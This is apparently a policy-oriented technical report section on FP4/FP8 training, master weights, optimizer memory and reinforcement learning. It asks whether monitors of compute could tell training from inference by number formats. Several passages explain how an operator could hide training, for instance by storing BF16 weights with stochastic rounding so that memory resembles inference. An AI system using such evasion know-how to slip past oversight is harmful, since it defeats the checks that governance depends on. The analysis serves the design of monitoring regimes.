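The two AMD papers report different results from adding randomness. In Cim and colleagues' runs, training failed to reach the target when they added stochastic rounding or random signs to the full MXFP4 setup, whereas Wang and colleagues used both successfully. The two groups trained different models, and Cim and colleagues also applied the transform to the forward and input-gradient multiplications. They warn that a recipe that works for one model may not work for another. A monitor therefore could not assume that every FP4 run uses the same techniques.

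### Which ingredients matter

Agrusa and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, compared NVFP4 recipes on an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, training on up to 1 trillion tokens. Their best combination, Mosaic, finished with a training loss less than 1.2% above BF16 on the smaller model and less than 0.81% above it on the larger one. It improved on NVIDIA's 2025 recipe by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points, respectively. Repeated runs of the 2025 recipe differed by at most about 0.06%, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

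Mosaic keeps the last 15% of the network in BF16. Without this, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, even with every other improvement.

Mosaic replaces most of the other ingredients. It returns to separate row and column blocks for the weights, but computes the column version from weights already rounded for the forward pass, which keeps the two versions similar. It replaces stochastic rounding of the gradients with MS-EDEN, which combines random rotations with corrections to the block scales. Like stochastic rounding, MS-EDEN is correct on average, but it makes smaller errors. For weights and activations, Mosaic adds Four Over Six, which chooses between two scales for each block. Introducing MS-EDEN and Four Over Six in the backward pass gave the largest single gain.

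| Ingredient | Evidence that it matters | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Last layers in BF16 | an 8-billion-parameter model diverged without them | nothing demonstrated at this scale |
| Unbiased rounding of gradients | removing stochastic rounding hurt the 12-billion-parameter model | MS-EDEN instead of stochastic rounding |
| Hadamard transform for weight gradients | removing it hurt the 12-billion-parameter model | other sizes and sign patterns |
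| Two-dimensional weight scales | removing them hurt the 12-billion-parameter model | row and column blocks, with the column version computed from rounded weights |

Small experiments can give the wrong answer to such questions. A close variant of Mosaic had worked with every layer in FP4, but on small models and in short runs. In the comparison by Agrusa and colleagues, the ranking of recipes did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. AMD's run on GPT-OSS-20B ended long before that point.

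The finding about the last layers comes from one model family, and another number format might remove the need to keep those layers in BF16. Hu describes a scheme by Hu, Luschi and Balanca that gives the block scales more range and uses FP4 in every eligible internal linear layer, without Hadamard transforms. A monitor should therefore treat BF16 layers as common in today's FP4 training but not required.

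### Released models pretrained in FP4

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family provides the clearest evidence that developers use FP4 in production. Its smallest model, Nano, was still a BF16 model.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Pretraining tokens | Main operand format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion (3 billion) | 25 trillion | BF16 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion (12 billion) | 25 trillion | NVFP4 |
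| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | NVFP4 |

These runs used native FP4 multiplications for the forward pass, the input gradients and the weight gradients, with some exceptions. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the last 15% of the network, the embeddings, the linear layers around attention and a few others stayed in BF16. The output layers of the Mamba blocks used MXFP8, because in tests on Nano up to 40% of their values had rounded to zero in NVFP4.

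Some values still underflowed, and by the end of Super's pretraining, 7% of the weight gradients were exactly zero. In tests on Nano, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 after 1 trillion tokens. One cause was the two-dimensional weight scales, since small weights can round to zero when they are in the same square as large ones. NVIDIA tried switching Super to MXFP8 from 19 trillion to 20.6 trillion tokens. The loss improved but the task scores did not, so the final model comes from the run that stayed in NVFP4.

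*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses short BF16 runs, rather than a complete one, to estimate how much FP4 training raises the loss. NVIDIA took checkpoints at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, continued training each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the loss with that of the NVFP4 run. The average gap was below 0.4%. This measure is indirect because a model trained in BF16 from the beginning might have reached a lower loss.

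Ultra's training diverged twice. The first divergence came after about 8 trillion tokens, because NVIDIA had started adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to save time. Some of these gradients came from extra layers that predict further ahead and count for only 5% each in the loss, so their contributions were small enough to be lost to rounding in a BF16 sum. NVIDIA solved the problem by returning to an earlier checkpoint and to FP32 sums. This suggests that higher-precision gradient sums can be necessary, at least in one layer of one model.

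The second divergence came at about 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA did not find its cause. Switching everything to BF16 did not help, so FP4 rounding at that stage is an unlikely explanation, though earlier rounding could have contributed. NVIDIA went back to about 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate early and ended the run at 20 trillion.

The format of a published model does not reveal how the developer trained it. NVIDIA released the base versions of Super and Ultra in BF16, although it had pretrained both in NVFP4. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA made the published NVFP4 versions of two later models by quantizing them after training. Super 3.5 started from Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA had pretrained in FP4, but Lightning 3.5 started from Nano, which it had trained in BF16.

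### How far the evidence extends

The Nemotron runs show that a very large model can be pretrained with most of its matrix-multiplication operands in FP4, but they don't show how widely other developers use the format. Others can copy the method, since NVIDIA sells the chips and has published the recipe and the software. As with FP8, there is little public information about the precision used to train the leading closed models. AMD has shown interest in MXFP4 through its experiments, but these are not evidence of production use, and no published MXFP4 run is nearly as long as the Nemotron runs.

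Pretraining an entire large model in FP4 is still an extrapolation, and so is removing the FP32 storage. Suppressing oscillation involves small changes to the master weights, so it requires training to keep those weights in a finer format than FP4. The tests by Agrusa and colleagues also do not show whether their conclusions apply to later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

A monitor can no longer assume that a workload dominated by native FP4 multiplications is inference. The same chips can use NVFP4 operands to serve a quantized Nemotron model or to pretrain its successor. Simulated FP4 training uses BF16 operands, so a monitor also can't infer the operand format from the label "FP4 training".

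## Master weights and optimizer state

NVIDIA's FP4 training runs multiply 4-bit numbers but still apply every update to a 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master weights. Before a multiplication, the program makes a fresh rounded copy of the master weights and later discards it, so the rounding error doesn't carry over to the next step. Rounding the master weights themselves would do lasting damage, because every later update starts from the stored value and whatever rounding removes is lost. Developers also gain less from storing weights in fewer bits than from multiplying in fewer bits, which speeds up the arithmetic. Smaller storage mainly saves memory, and developers can instead spread the stored weights over more chips.

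### Updates smaller than the gap

Just above 1, E4M3 values are 0.125 apart, so round-to-nearest discards any increase to a weight of 1 that is smaller than 0.0625. In FP4 with a scale of 1, the increase has to exceed 0.25. AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0001 usually moves a weight by less than 0.0001 per step. Even for a more typical weight of 0.02, the threshold in E4M3 is about 0.001, ten times the largest usual update.

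A master copy lets such updates add up. If a master weight of 1 rises by 0.001 per step, its FP8 copy stays at 1 for 62 steps and jumps to 1.125 at the 63rd.

Even the total change from a fine-tuning run can be too small to represent in these formats. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, fine-tuned NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. They took the correction at step 100, added it to the original weights, and rounded the sums to the formats in which NVIDIA publishes the model.

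| Storage format | Part of the model | Share of the change that survived rounding |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | all adapted layers | 34% |
| FP8 | attention layers | 12% |
| FP8 | input layers of the Mamba blocks | 8% |
| NVFP4 | experts that process every token | 0% |

The median change was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring BF16 values, and no 4-bit code changed in NVFP4. These results show how much learning can take place below the resolution of the formats used for serving. The percentages do not apply to pretraining, which moves weights much farther than the correction that Sandha and colleagues deliberately kept small.

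### Bytes per parameter

The following table lists the bytes a program stores for each parameter and the total for a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3. The first moment is a running average of a weight's gradients, and the second moment is a running average of their squares.

| Set-up | Working weights | Gradients | Master weights | First moment | Second moment | Bytes per parameter | Total for 671 billion |
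|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic mixed precision | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 10.7 TB |
| DeepSeek-V3's choices | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 9.4 TB |
| NVFP4 training | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 12.1 TB |
| FP8 weights without master weights (ECO) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 7.4 TB |
| BF16 for everything | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5.4 TB |
| 24-bit master weights, 8-bit moments (FlashOptim) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4.7 TB |
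| Inference in BF16 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.3 TB |
| Inference in FP8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 TB |
| Inference in NVFP4 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.38 TB |

The DeepSeek-V3 row follows the accounting in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. For NVFP4 training, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* gives FP32 for every component except the working weights. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained with NVIDIA's NVFP4 software, adds that the working weights stay in BF16. The ECO row assumes 16-bit gradients. NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits (0.5625 bytes) per value, including its block scales.

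NVFP4 training has the narrowest operands in the table but the largest stored state, because it accumulates gradients in FP32, while the classic recipe uses 16-bit gradients. If the program rounded the master weights directly to FP4 and kept only that copy besides the master weights, the total would be about 16.6 bytes per parameter. Classic training takes 28 times as much memory as NVFP4 inference with the same model, but only 8 times as much as BF16 inference.

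The table leaves out activations, which can take more memory than everything in it. For DeepSeek-V3 in BF16 on 256 GPUs, the Megatron Core paper reports 36.4 GB per GPU for weights and gradients, 32.1 GB for master weights and moments, and 131 GB for activations before any memory-saving measures. Inference also needs memory that the table leaves out, mainly for the attention data kept for each conversation. The training figures in the table are for training that changes every weight. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, so it needs gradients, master weights and moments only for those.

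Developers shard this memory, dividing it among many chips. When training uses d copies of the model, each copy can keep its own working weights and gradients but only a 1/d share of the master weights and moments. With DeepSeek-V3's formats, each copy then needs 6 + 8/d bytes per parameter, or 6.5 bytes if d is 16. If the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 had stored every value only once, the 9.4 TB would have come to 4.6 GB per chip. Training can therefore need only modestly more memory per chip than inference, even though it needs much more across the whole cluster.

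The program can also move master weights and moments to host memory between updates. For DeepSeek-V3, this frees 15 to 20 GB per GPU and adds 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per step. Much of the wide state is then off the GPU during the forward and backward passes.

### Narrower moments

Moments tolerate narrow formats better than master weights do, because rounding errors in the moments decay and errors in the weights do not. If each step keeps 90% of the first moment and takes 10% from the new gradient, about 35% of a rounding error is left after ten steps.

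Nikdan and colleagues note that the second moment is often more sensitive to low precision than the first. One likely reason is that it can change very slowly. At PyTorch's default setting, each step replaces 0.1% of it, a change that BF16 usually rounds away unless the new gradient is unusually large. Many developers of large models replace 5% per step instead. At that setting, Singh found in a simulation that storing the moments in BF16 changed AdamW's average step by less than 0.2%. NVIDIA's software can store moments in BF16 or FP8, but converts them to FP32 to compute each update.

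Researchers have reduced both moments further, to 8 bits (Dettmers and colleagues) and then 4 bits (Li and colleagues, 2023), according to *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). FlashOptim stores them as 8-bit integers in groups of 32 that share a scale. Most moments are much smaller than the largest in their group, so evenly spaced integers represent them poorly. A first moment of 0.003 times the largest, for example, would round to zero. FlashOptim therefore transforms each scaled value x to 2x/(1 + |x|) before rounding. This turns 0.003 into about 0.006, which rounds to 1/127, and reversing the transformation gives about 0.004.

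For second moments, the program takes the square root before rounding. If a second moment is a ten-thousandth of the largest, its square root is a hundredth of the largest square root, which 8 bits can still represent. Rounding it to zero would be dangerous because AdamW divides by the square root of the second moment. Training diverged when Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues left out these transformations.

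They also shortened the master weights to 24 bits by splitting each one into a BF16 weight and an 8-bit correction. The correction records where the true value lies between the BF16 weight and the nearest rounding boundary. For a master weight of 1.001, the BF16 part is 1.0 and the boundary is 0.0039 away. The correction is 0.001/0.0039 × 127, or 33 after rounding, and the two parts together give 1.001015. The program also uses the BF16 part as the working weight, so it doesn't need a second copy.

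FlashOptim ran as fast as standard optimizers and caused no measurable loss of quality in the paper's image and language tests. It cut peak memory for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B from 175 to 113 GiB. If the program applies each gradient as soon as it is ready, then frees its memory, the total falls from 7 to 5 bytes per parameter, but this doesn't work when training adds up gradients over several batches. A monitor who searched the memory for FP32 master weights would find only an array of BF16 numbers, which looks like a model ready for inference, and arrays of 8-bit integers.

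### BF16 weights with stochastic rounding

Many developers of small models already train without a higher-precision copy of the weights, often by accident. Singh sampled 300 public fine-tunes of SmolVLA, the robot model in his experiments. Of the 291 that published full weights, 289 stored the trained part in BF16, as the software does by default during training. In 40 that he examined more closely, a median of 22% of the sampled weights were identical to those of the original model. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports a similar effect in a language model with half a billion parameters. After 40 steps without an FP32 copy, 93% of its weights were unchanged at a learning rate of 0.000005, and 99% at a tenth of that rate.

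Stochastic rounding preserves small updates on average. If the program adds 0.001 to a BF16 weight of 1, the weight has a 12.8% chance of rising to 1.0078 and otherwise stays at 1. After 100 such updates, the weight averages 1.1 and is typically within 0.03 of that value. In E4M3 the average is also 1.1, but each update has only a 0.8% chance of raising the weight, by a step of 0.125. After 100 updates, there is a 45% chance that the weight hasn't changed.

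Larger batches do not remove this noise from the weights. *Training with Fewer Bits* (Liu, Andronic and colleagues, 2025) analyses stochastic rounding in each part of a training step. Rounding errors in activations and gradients are independent from one example to the next, so they average out over a batch. Compensating for one less bit of precision there requires a batch at most four times as large, and about twice as large in the paper's experiments. All examples in a batch share the same rounded weights, so rounding errors in the weights don't average out over the batch.

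Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness* that drawing a random number to round each gradient value could make INT8 training on a Google TPU slower than BF16 training. Rounding the stored weights needs far fewer random numbers, since it happens once per step rather than once per token. The paper's INT8 method, which shares random numbers among the gradient values of a token, still produces weight gradients in FP32 and leaves the AdamW update unchanged.

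*M+Adam* (Liang, Loeschcke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to train without wide master weights. The gaps between floating-point numbers grow with the numbers themselves, so AdamW's steps can be too small to change large weights. The paper's optimizer moves these weights by adding a second step proportional to the weight's size, while the usual AdamW step can still change a weight's sign or move it away from zero. The table shows perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after training on 20 tokens per parameter.

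| Stored weights | Operands | Optimizer | 350 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | TF32 | AdamW | 15.96 | 14.01 |
| BF16 | BF16 | AdamW | 19.16 | 15.64 |
| BF16 | BF16 | AdamW with stochastic rounding | 18.72 | 14.35 |
| BF16 | BF16 | M+Adam | 16.61 | 14.14 |
| BF16 | FP8 | M+Adam | 17.91 | 15.69 |
| FP8 | FP8 | M+Adam | 19.40 | 16.71 |
| NVFP4 | FP8 | M+Adam | 20.80 | 17.69 |

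At 1 billion parameters, BF16 weights with stochastic rounding came within 2.4% of FP32, and M+Adam came within 1%. At 350 million parameters, the gap with stochastic rounding was 17%, so the close match is not dependable. With FP8 operands throughout, storing the weights in FP8 instead of BF16 raised perplexity by 6.5%, and storing them in NVFP4 raised it by 13%.

The two setups in the FP32 comparison also differ in optimizer, not only in storage precision. In the smallest models, M+Adam slightly outperformed AdamW with FP32 weights, which narrower storage cannot explain. M+Adam keeps a third running average for each weight and made training 6–9% slower at 1 billion parameters.

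### How ECO removes the master weights

ECO, which Nikdan and colleagues published in January 2026, stores only the rounded weights and passes the rounding error to the optimizer's momentum (the first moment). The next update then includes what rounding removed from the last one.

The derivation is easiest for plain gradient descent with momentum. Let θ be the master weight, θ̂ its rounded value and e = θ − θ̂ the rounding error. With gradient g, learning rate η and momentum factor β, ordinary training computes

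m′ = β m + (1 − β) g

θ′ = θ − η m′

where m′ and θ′ are the new momentum and master weight. Without a master copy, the program has to start from θ̂, which is off by e. Suppose it stores m − e/(ηβ) in place of m. The next momentum is then

β (m − e/(ηβ)) + (1 − β) g = m′ − e/η

and the update gives

θ̂ − η (m′ − e/η) = θ̂ + e − η m′ = θ − η m′

This is exactly the new master weight. The program rounds it, which produces a new error e′. The momentum still contains a leftover −e/η, so the program adds e/η back and then inserts the new error:

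m ← m + e/η − e′/(ηβ)

Nikdan and colleagues prove that this rule gives the same rounded weights at every step as training with master weights. It saves nothing, however, because the program has to store the old error e for every weight until the next step. They observed in a 30-million-parameter model that consecutive errors were similar in size and direction, so ECO treats them as equal:

m ← m + (1/η)(1 − 1/β) e′

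ECO needs no additional memory because the program can compute e′ during rounding and then discard it. With β = 0.9, the factor 1 − 1/β is about −0.11. For Adam, each weight's effective learning rate replaces η in the rule.

The approximation makes the weights respond late. For example, an E4M3 weight might start at 1, with β = 0.9, round-to-nearest and a constant gradient that would raise a master weight by 0.001 per step. With a master copy, the FP8 weight first jumps at step 63 and then about every 125 steps. With neither a master copy nor ECO, the weight never moves. With ECO, the momentum grows by a tenth of its original value at each step until it can push the weight across the rounding boundary, which takes about 617 steps. After that, the weight jumps about every 125 steps, as it does with a master copy.

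### What ECO's convergence theorem says

Training converges when the gradient approaches zero. For ECO with a learning rate of at most 1/(2L), Nikdan and colleagues prove that the smallest expected squared gradient over T steps is at most

4(f₀ − f\*)/(ηT) + 4η²β²L²G²/(1 − β)² + 4L²σ²/(1 − β²)

Here f₀ is the starting loss and f\* is a lower bound on the loss. L limits how fast the gradient can change, G limits its size, and σ² is the variance of the rounding error. The first term shrinks with more steps and the second with a lower learning rate. The third remains however small the first two get, so the theorem guarantees only that training gets close to a point where the loss is flat.

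Some error is unavoidable because even a perfect master weight has to be rounded before use. For a simple quadratic loss and a learning rate near zero, the expected squared gradient is L²σ² with master weights and L²σ²/(1 − β²) with ECO, which is 5.3 times as large when β is 0.9. Dropping the master weights without ECO gives about Lσ²/(2η), which grows without limit as the learning rate falls. It is 50 times the master-weight value at ηL = 0.01 and 500 times at 0.001. This comparison assumes that rounding adds the same amount of noise however small the update. With fixed scales, stochastic rounding adds less noise to smaller updates, so dropping the master weights may cause less error in practice than the formula implies.

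The theorem assumes that rounding errors average to zero, as they do with stochastic rounding. A separate bound for round-to-nearest has 1/(1 − β)² where the theorem has 1/(1 − β²). When β is 0.9, these are 100 and 5.3 respectively. Both results cover plain gradient descent with momentum, but the language-model experiments used AdamW.

### ECO's experiments

Nikdan and colleagues pretrained models of 30 to 800 million parameters on 100 tokens per parameter, using E4M3 for weights and activations in the forward pass. The table gives the final validation loss for three of the six sizes.

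| Method | 30 million | 430 million | 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 with master weights | 3.3238 | 2.6464 | 2.5306 |
| FP8 with master weights | 3.3248 | 2.6490 | 2.5343 |
| FP8 without master weights, round-to-nearest | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| FP8 without master weights, stochastic rounding | 3.4008 | 2.8378 | 2.9471 |
| ECO, round-to-nearest | 3.3640 | 2.7237 | 2.6046 |
| ECO, stochastic rounding | 3.3317 | 2.6544 | 2.5399 |

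With stochastic rounding, ECO's loss at 800 million parameters was only 0.2% above that of FP8 training with master weights. Stochastic rounding alone produced an 800-million-parameter model that was worse than the 430-million-parameter one.

ECO also nearly matched the master-weight results for Gemma 3 1B, trained on 40 billion tokens, and for a mixture-of-experts model with 2.1 billion parameters, in which only the experts' layers used FP8. In the mixture-of-experts model, it cut the memory for master weights and moments by 25%, from 12 to 9 bytes per parameter. The 9-byte figure is lower than the 11 bytes in the table of set-ups because it leaves out gradients.

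The largest test fine-tuned DeepSeek-MoE-16B with its weights in INT4. Without master weights or ECO, training diverged under both kinds of rounding. With ECO, the training loss matched that of the runs that kept master weights. Task scores were also similar. On MMLU, ECO scored 38.4% and 38.6% with the two kinds of rounding, compared with 38.6% and 37.9% with master weights. The original model had scored 37.6%, so fine-tuning barely changed the score, and MMLU could only have revealed serious damage.

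These experiments removed the wide weights but kept the wide optimizer state. ECO uses 9 bytes per parameter, 8 of which hold the two moments in FP32, and the momentum now also carries the rounding error. In the example with an E4M3 weight, the momentum has to grow to about 60 times its normal size in steps of about 0.1. BF16 values between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so BF16 momentum with round-to-nearest would stop growing at 32 and the weight would never move. Stochastic rounding might avoid this, but Nikdan and colleagues did not test ECO with narrow moments. ECO also works best on chips that support stochastic rounding, and not all chips do.

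### Is wide state necessary?

Training does not mathematically require FP32 master weights. An optimizer makes no progress if round-to-nearest erases all its updates, so training has to store the lost part, use stochastic rounding or take larger steps. FP32 master weights are the most convenient way to store the lost part, but it can also be kept in an 8-bit correction to a BF16 weight or, as in ECO, in the optimizer's momentum.

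Training doesn't require any particular kind of optimizer state either. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues list optimizers that keep much less state. Adafactor replaces the second moments of a weight matrix with statistics for its rows and columns, and Lion keeps only the first moment. A developer who switches from AdamW may need different settings and more computing time.

At the largest scale, however, the FP8 and FP4 runs that disclose their stored formats, including those of DeepSeek, SKT and NVIDIA, kept FP32 master weights. Nikdan and colleagues list Kimi K2, another large Chinese model, among the systems that explicitly keep high-precision weights for updates. They also cite a report from the developers of FP8-LM, an earlier training system, that applying updates in FP8 fails in large language models. *Dory1.0-4B* describes a run that used NVFP4 for even the first and last decoder layers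 for 4.5 trillion tokens, against NVIDIA's advice to keep some layers in wider formats, but kept the master weights, moments and gradient sums in FP32.

It is too early to assume that ECO works for a frontier model. The largest pretraining run with ECO had 2.1 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 320 times as many. Some failures of FP8 and FP4 training appeared only after hundreds of billions of tokens, while Gemma 3 1B received only 40 billion in ECO's test. However, DeepMind had earlier trained a large model, Gopher, with BF16 weights, and it was usable despite its lost updates.

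Developers' continued use of master weights is also weak evidence that training needs them, because developers have had little reason to give them up. Sharding the copy across devices reduces how much each one has to store, and activations often take more memory anyway. An operator who wanted to hide training might accept a somewhat worse model or a longer run to avoid keeping master weights. The easiest substitute would be BF16 weights with stochastic rounding, since the stored weights would then have the same format as in ordinary BF16 inference.

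Training's extra memory is harder to remove than its wide formats. FlashOptim stores no number wider than 16 bits in its weights or moments, but it still needs 5 bytes per parameter. That is the smallest total here for training every weight with AdamW, and it is 2.5 times what BF16 inference needs for its weights. For a model with 671 billion parameters, FlashOptim needs 3.4 TB, compared with 1.3 TB for the BF16 inference weights.

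## Workloads in which training and inference share number formats

A number format is evidence of training only if permitted inference does not use it in the same way. By 2026 that is rarely true, because inference services use all the main operand formats of training and keep parts of the model in BF16 or FP32. Some kinds of training also spend most of their time generating text, with the same software and formats as a public inference service. Whether a rule would count such workloads as training depends on whether it covers any computation that changes a model's weights, only computation that uses gradients, or only runs above a certain amount of computing.

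### How operators serve models in 2026

A single service can use several formats at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. The experts' weights are in MXFP4, and the chip multiplies them by FP8 activations. The cache of attention data for earlier tokens is mostly in FP8, but the values that encode position are in BF16. A small component that selects which earlier tokens matter runs in FP4.

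In August, NVIDIA (2026) published an NVFP4 version of this model that quantizes weights and activations, but only in the experts' linear layers. On six tests, its scores ranged from 0.9 points below the FP8 version to 1.8 points above it. Most of the scores came from single runs, so the differences may be noise. FP8 also remains common. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SKT released the successor to A.X K1 in FP8, with one scale per 128 × 128 block of weights, because the main serving programs support that layout.

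In inference, as in training, numbers can be stored at one precision and multiplied at another. *MXCode* (Kolhe, Demirkiran and colleagues, 2026) stores weights in about 2 bits each and expands them for multiplication to FP4, a format that Microsoft's Maia, NVIDIA's Blackwell and AMD's MI350 chips all support. INT4 weights are expanded further. *Low-Precision Training (FP8 & INT4)*, the documentation of the reinforcement-learning library Relax, pairs them with 16-bit activations, and the chip then effectively works in BF16, according to LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026).

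| Service | Stored weights | Numbers the chip multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Unquantized model | BF16 | BF16 by BF16 |
| INT4 weights with 16-bit activations | INT4 | BF16 by BF16 |
| A.X K2 as released | FP8 | FP8 by FP8 |
| DeepSeek-V4's experts | MXFP4 | FP4 by FP8 |
| NVIDIA's version of those experts | NVFP4 | FP4 by FP4 |
| MXCode | about 2 bits | FP4 by FP4 |

A service that uses 4-bit operands can still do much of its work in BF16. LMSYS, the organization behind the inference software SGLang, calculates that the experts hold 97.8% of DeepSeek-V3's weights. But each token passes through only nine experts per layer, and these make up about 62% of the weights used for that token. If an operator converts only the experts to FP4 and leaves the rest in BF16, about 38% of the weight multiplications stay in BF16. If FP4 runs four times as fast as BF16, those multiplications take about 70% of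 the arithmetic time.

Some uses of wider formats are hard to remove. In *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, the embeddings, the output head and the module that assigns tokens to experts stay in BF16. When a configuration error put the output head in 8 bits, the model's scores for the next token became invalid numbers. FP32 is also common in inference. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) notes that mainstream inference models use FP32 scale factors, and SGLang's NVFP4 mode computes a new FP32 scale for every token.

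Rounding does not distinguish training from inference. Any inference service with 8-bit or 4-bit activations rounds them for every token, and SGLang can load a BF16 model and convert its weights to NVFP4. A monitor who saw BF16 multiplications, FP32 scale factors and a program rounding weights could not conclude that training was taking place, because ordinary inference services do all of these things.

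### Quantization-aware training in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek adapted the model to its 4-bit experts after pretraining, with quantization-aware training. Each training step treats the experts' weights as follows:

1. The program rounds the FP32 master weights to MXFP4.
2. It expands the rounded weights to FP8 and runs the forward and backward passes with DeepSeek's existing FP8 training software.
3. It applies the resulting gradients directly to the FP32 master weights.

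The last step deliberately ignores the rounding, a shortcut called the straight-through estimator. A small change in a master weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the true gradient through the rounding is almost always zero, and a model trained with it would learn nothing. With a scale of 1, for example, a master weight of 1.2 becomes 1 in FP4. The program computes the gradient for a weight of 1 but applies it to the master weight, where small updates can add up.

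Expanding MXFP4 weights to DeepSeek's FP8 format loses no information, even though one FP8 scale replaces 512 MXFP4 scales. MXFP4 has one scale for every 32 weights, while the FP8 format has one for each 128 × 128 block. Every MXFP4 scale is a power of two, and multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent. The mantissa fits because FP4 has one mantissa bit and E4M3 has three. E4M3 also has two more exponent bits than FP4, which can hold the differences between the scales.

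An FP8 block can represent every possible FP4 value in its groups of 32 weights exactly, as long as the largest group scale in the block is at most 2¹⁴, or 16,384, times the smallest. For example, if one group has a scale of 4 and another has a scale of 1/8, a stored 3 in the first represents 12 and a stored 1.5 in the second represents 0.1875. With an FP8 scale of 1, E4M3 represents both exactly, as 1.5 × 2³ and 1.5 × 2⁻³. The limit is 2¹⁴ because E4M3 can cover group scales from 2⁻⁸ to 2⁶. FP4's maximum of 6 times 2⁶ is 384, which is within E4M3's limit of 448, and FP4's smallest positive value of 0.5 times 2⁻⁸ is 2⁻⁹, the smallest positive number in E4M3. DeepSeek checked that its weights stay within the permitted ratio.

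DeepSeek also reduces the precision of the gradients that chips send to each other. Each chip computes gradients from its own share of the data, and the optimizer needs their sum. DeepSeek rounds the experts' gradients to BF16 with stochastic rounding, which halves the traffic. The usual methods pass partial sums from chip to chip and round after each addition, which can lose small contributions to a long BF16 sum. DeepSeek instead sends each chip all the separate BF16 contributions for the weights it is responsible for. That chip adds them in FP32, and the FP32 sums stay inside it.

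The optimizer, Muon, adds another wide computation. It applies ten rounds of matrix multiplication to the momentum of each weight matrix, which DeepSeek found stable in BF16. Inference has no such step, but the step runs once per update rather than once per token, and BF16 multiplications are common in inference anyway.

A monitor who saw only operand formats would find FP8 multiplications during these updates, as in an ordinary FP8 service. They would see 4-bit weights when the model generates text for reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek then uses the FP4 weights directly, as it does in deployment. The FP32 master weights would still be the clearest difference from inference.

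A rule against changing a model's weights would cover fine-tuning, but a rule that limits only pretraining would permit it. Some permitted workloads would then also keep FP32 master weights and update them after every step. Even the strongest version of the precision argument, which relies on those weights, would therefore fail to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work.

### Generation and updates in reinforcement learning

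In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful answers more likely. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan et al., 2026) divides each step into three phases: the model generates answers, called rollouts; other models evaluate them, using only forward passes; and the training program updates the weights. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, generation took more than 70% of the time when answers were allowed to exceed 8,000 tokens.

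Developers usually generate answers with an inference engine such as SGLang and compute the updates with separate training software. Because the two programs round differently, an answer has probability μ in the inference engine and a slightly different probability π in the training software. The basic update rule is correct only if answers appear with probability π. If μ is 0.5 and π is 0.4, the answer appears 25% too often. Importance sampling corrects this on average by multiplying the answer's contribution by π/μ, here 0.8.

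The correction becomes unreliable for long answers, because the ratio π/μ is a product with one factor per token. If each factor is off by 0.1% in a random direction, the ratio for an answer of 8,000 tokens is typically off by about 9%. If all the errors are in the same direction, it is off by a factor of about 3,000. Developers therefore cap the ratio or discard answers whose ratio is too large.

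Qi and colleagues used two software frameworks to test how much of this problem comes from BF16. They selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved 20% to 80% of the time, so a model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them.

| Format for generation and training | Correction | Best accuracy on the training problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
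| BF16 | none | 73% and 84% in the two frameworks | collapsed |
| BF16 | capped ratio for each token | 82% and 88% | collapsed later |
| BF16 | ratio for the whole answer, extreme cases discarded | 95% | stable but slow |
| FP16 | ratio for the whole answer | 99% | stable |

For long answers, the mismatch between the training and inference programs was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. Training in BF16 was also stable when the model generated its answers in FP32, but this made generation almost three times slower. The best combination used the same 16-bit format for training and inference.

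The same pattern holds for FP8. Many developers had generated answers in FP8 to save time while training in BF16. Xi and colleagues found that this mixed method worked with answers of up to 4,000 tokens, fell behind at 8,000 and collapsed within about 20 steps at 16,000. It also did worse on tasks that were hard for the model. They then used the same FP8 rounding for generation and for the forward pass of training, keeping a BF16 master copy of the weights. Accuracy came within about 1% of BF16 training, while the mixed method lost more than 5%, and the whole process ran up to 16% faster than in BF16. *FP8-RL* (2026) also cites a smaller mismatch as a reason to use FP8 for both generation and training.

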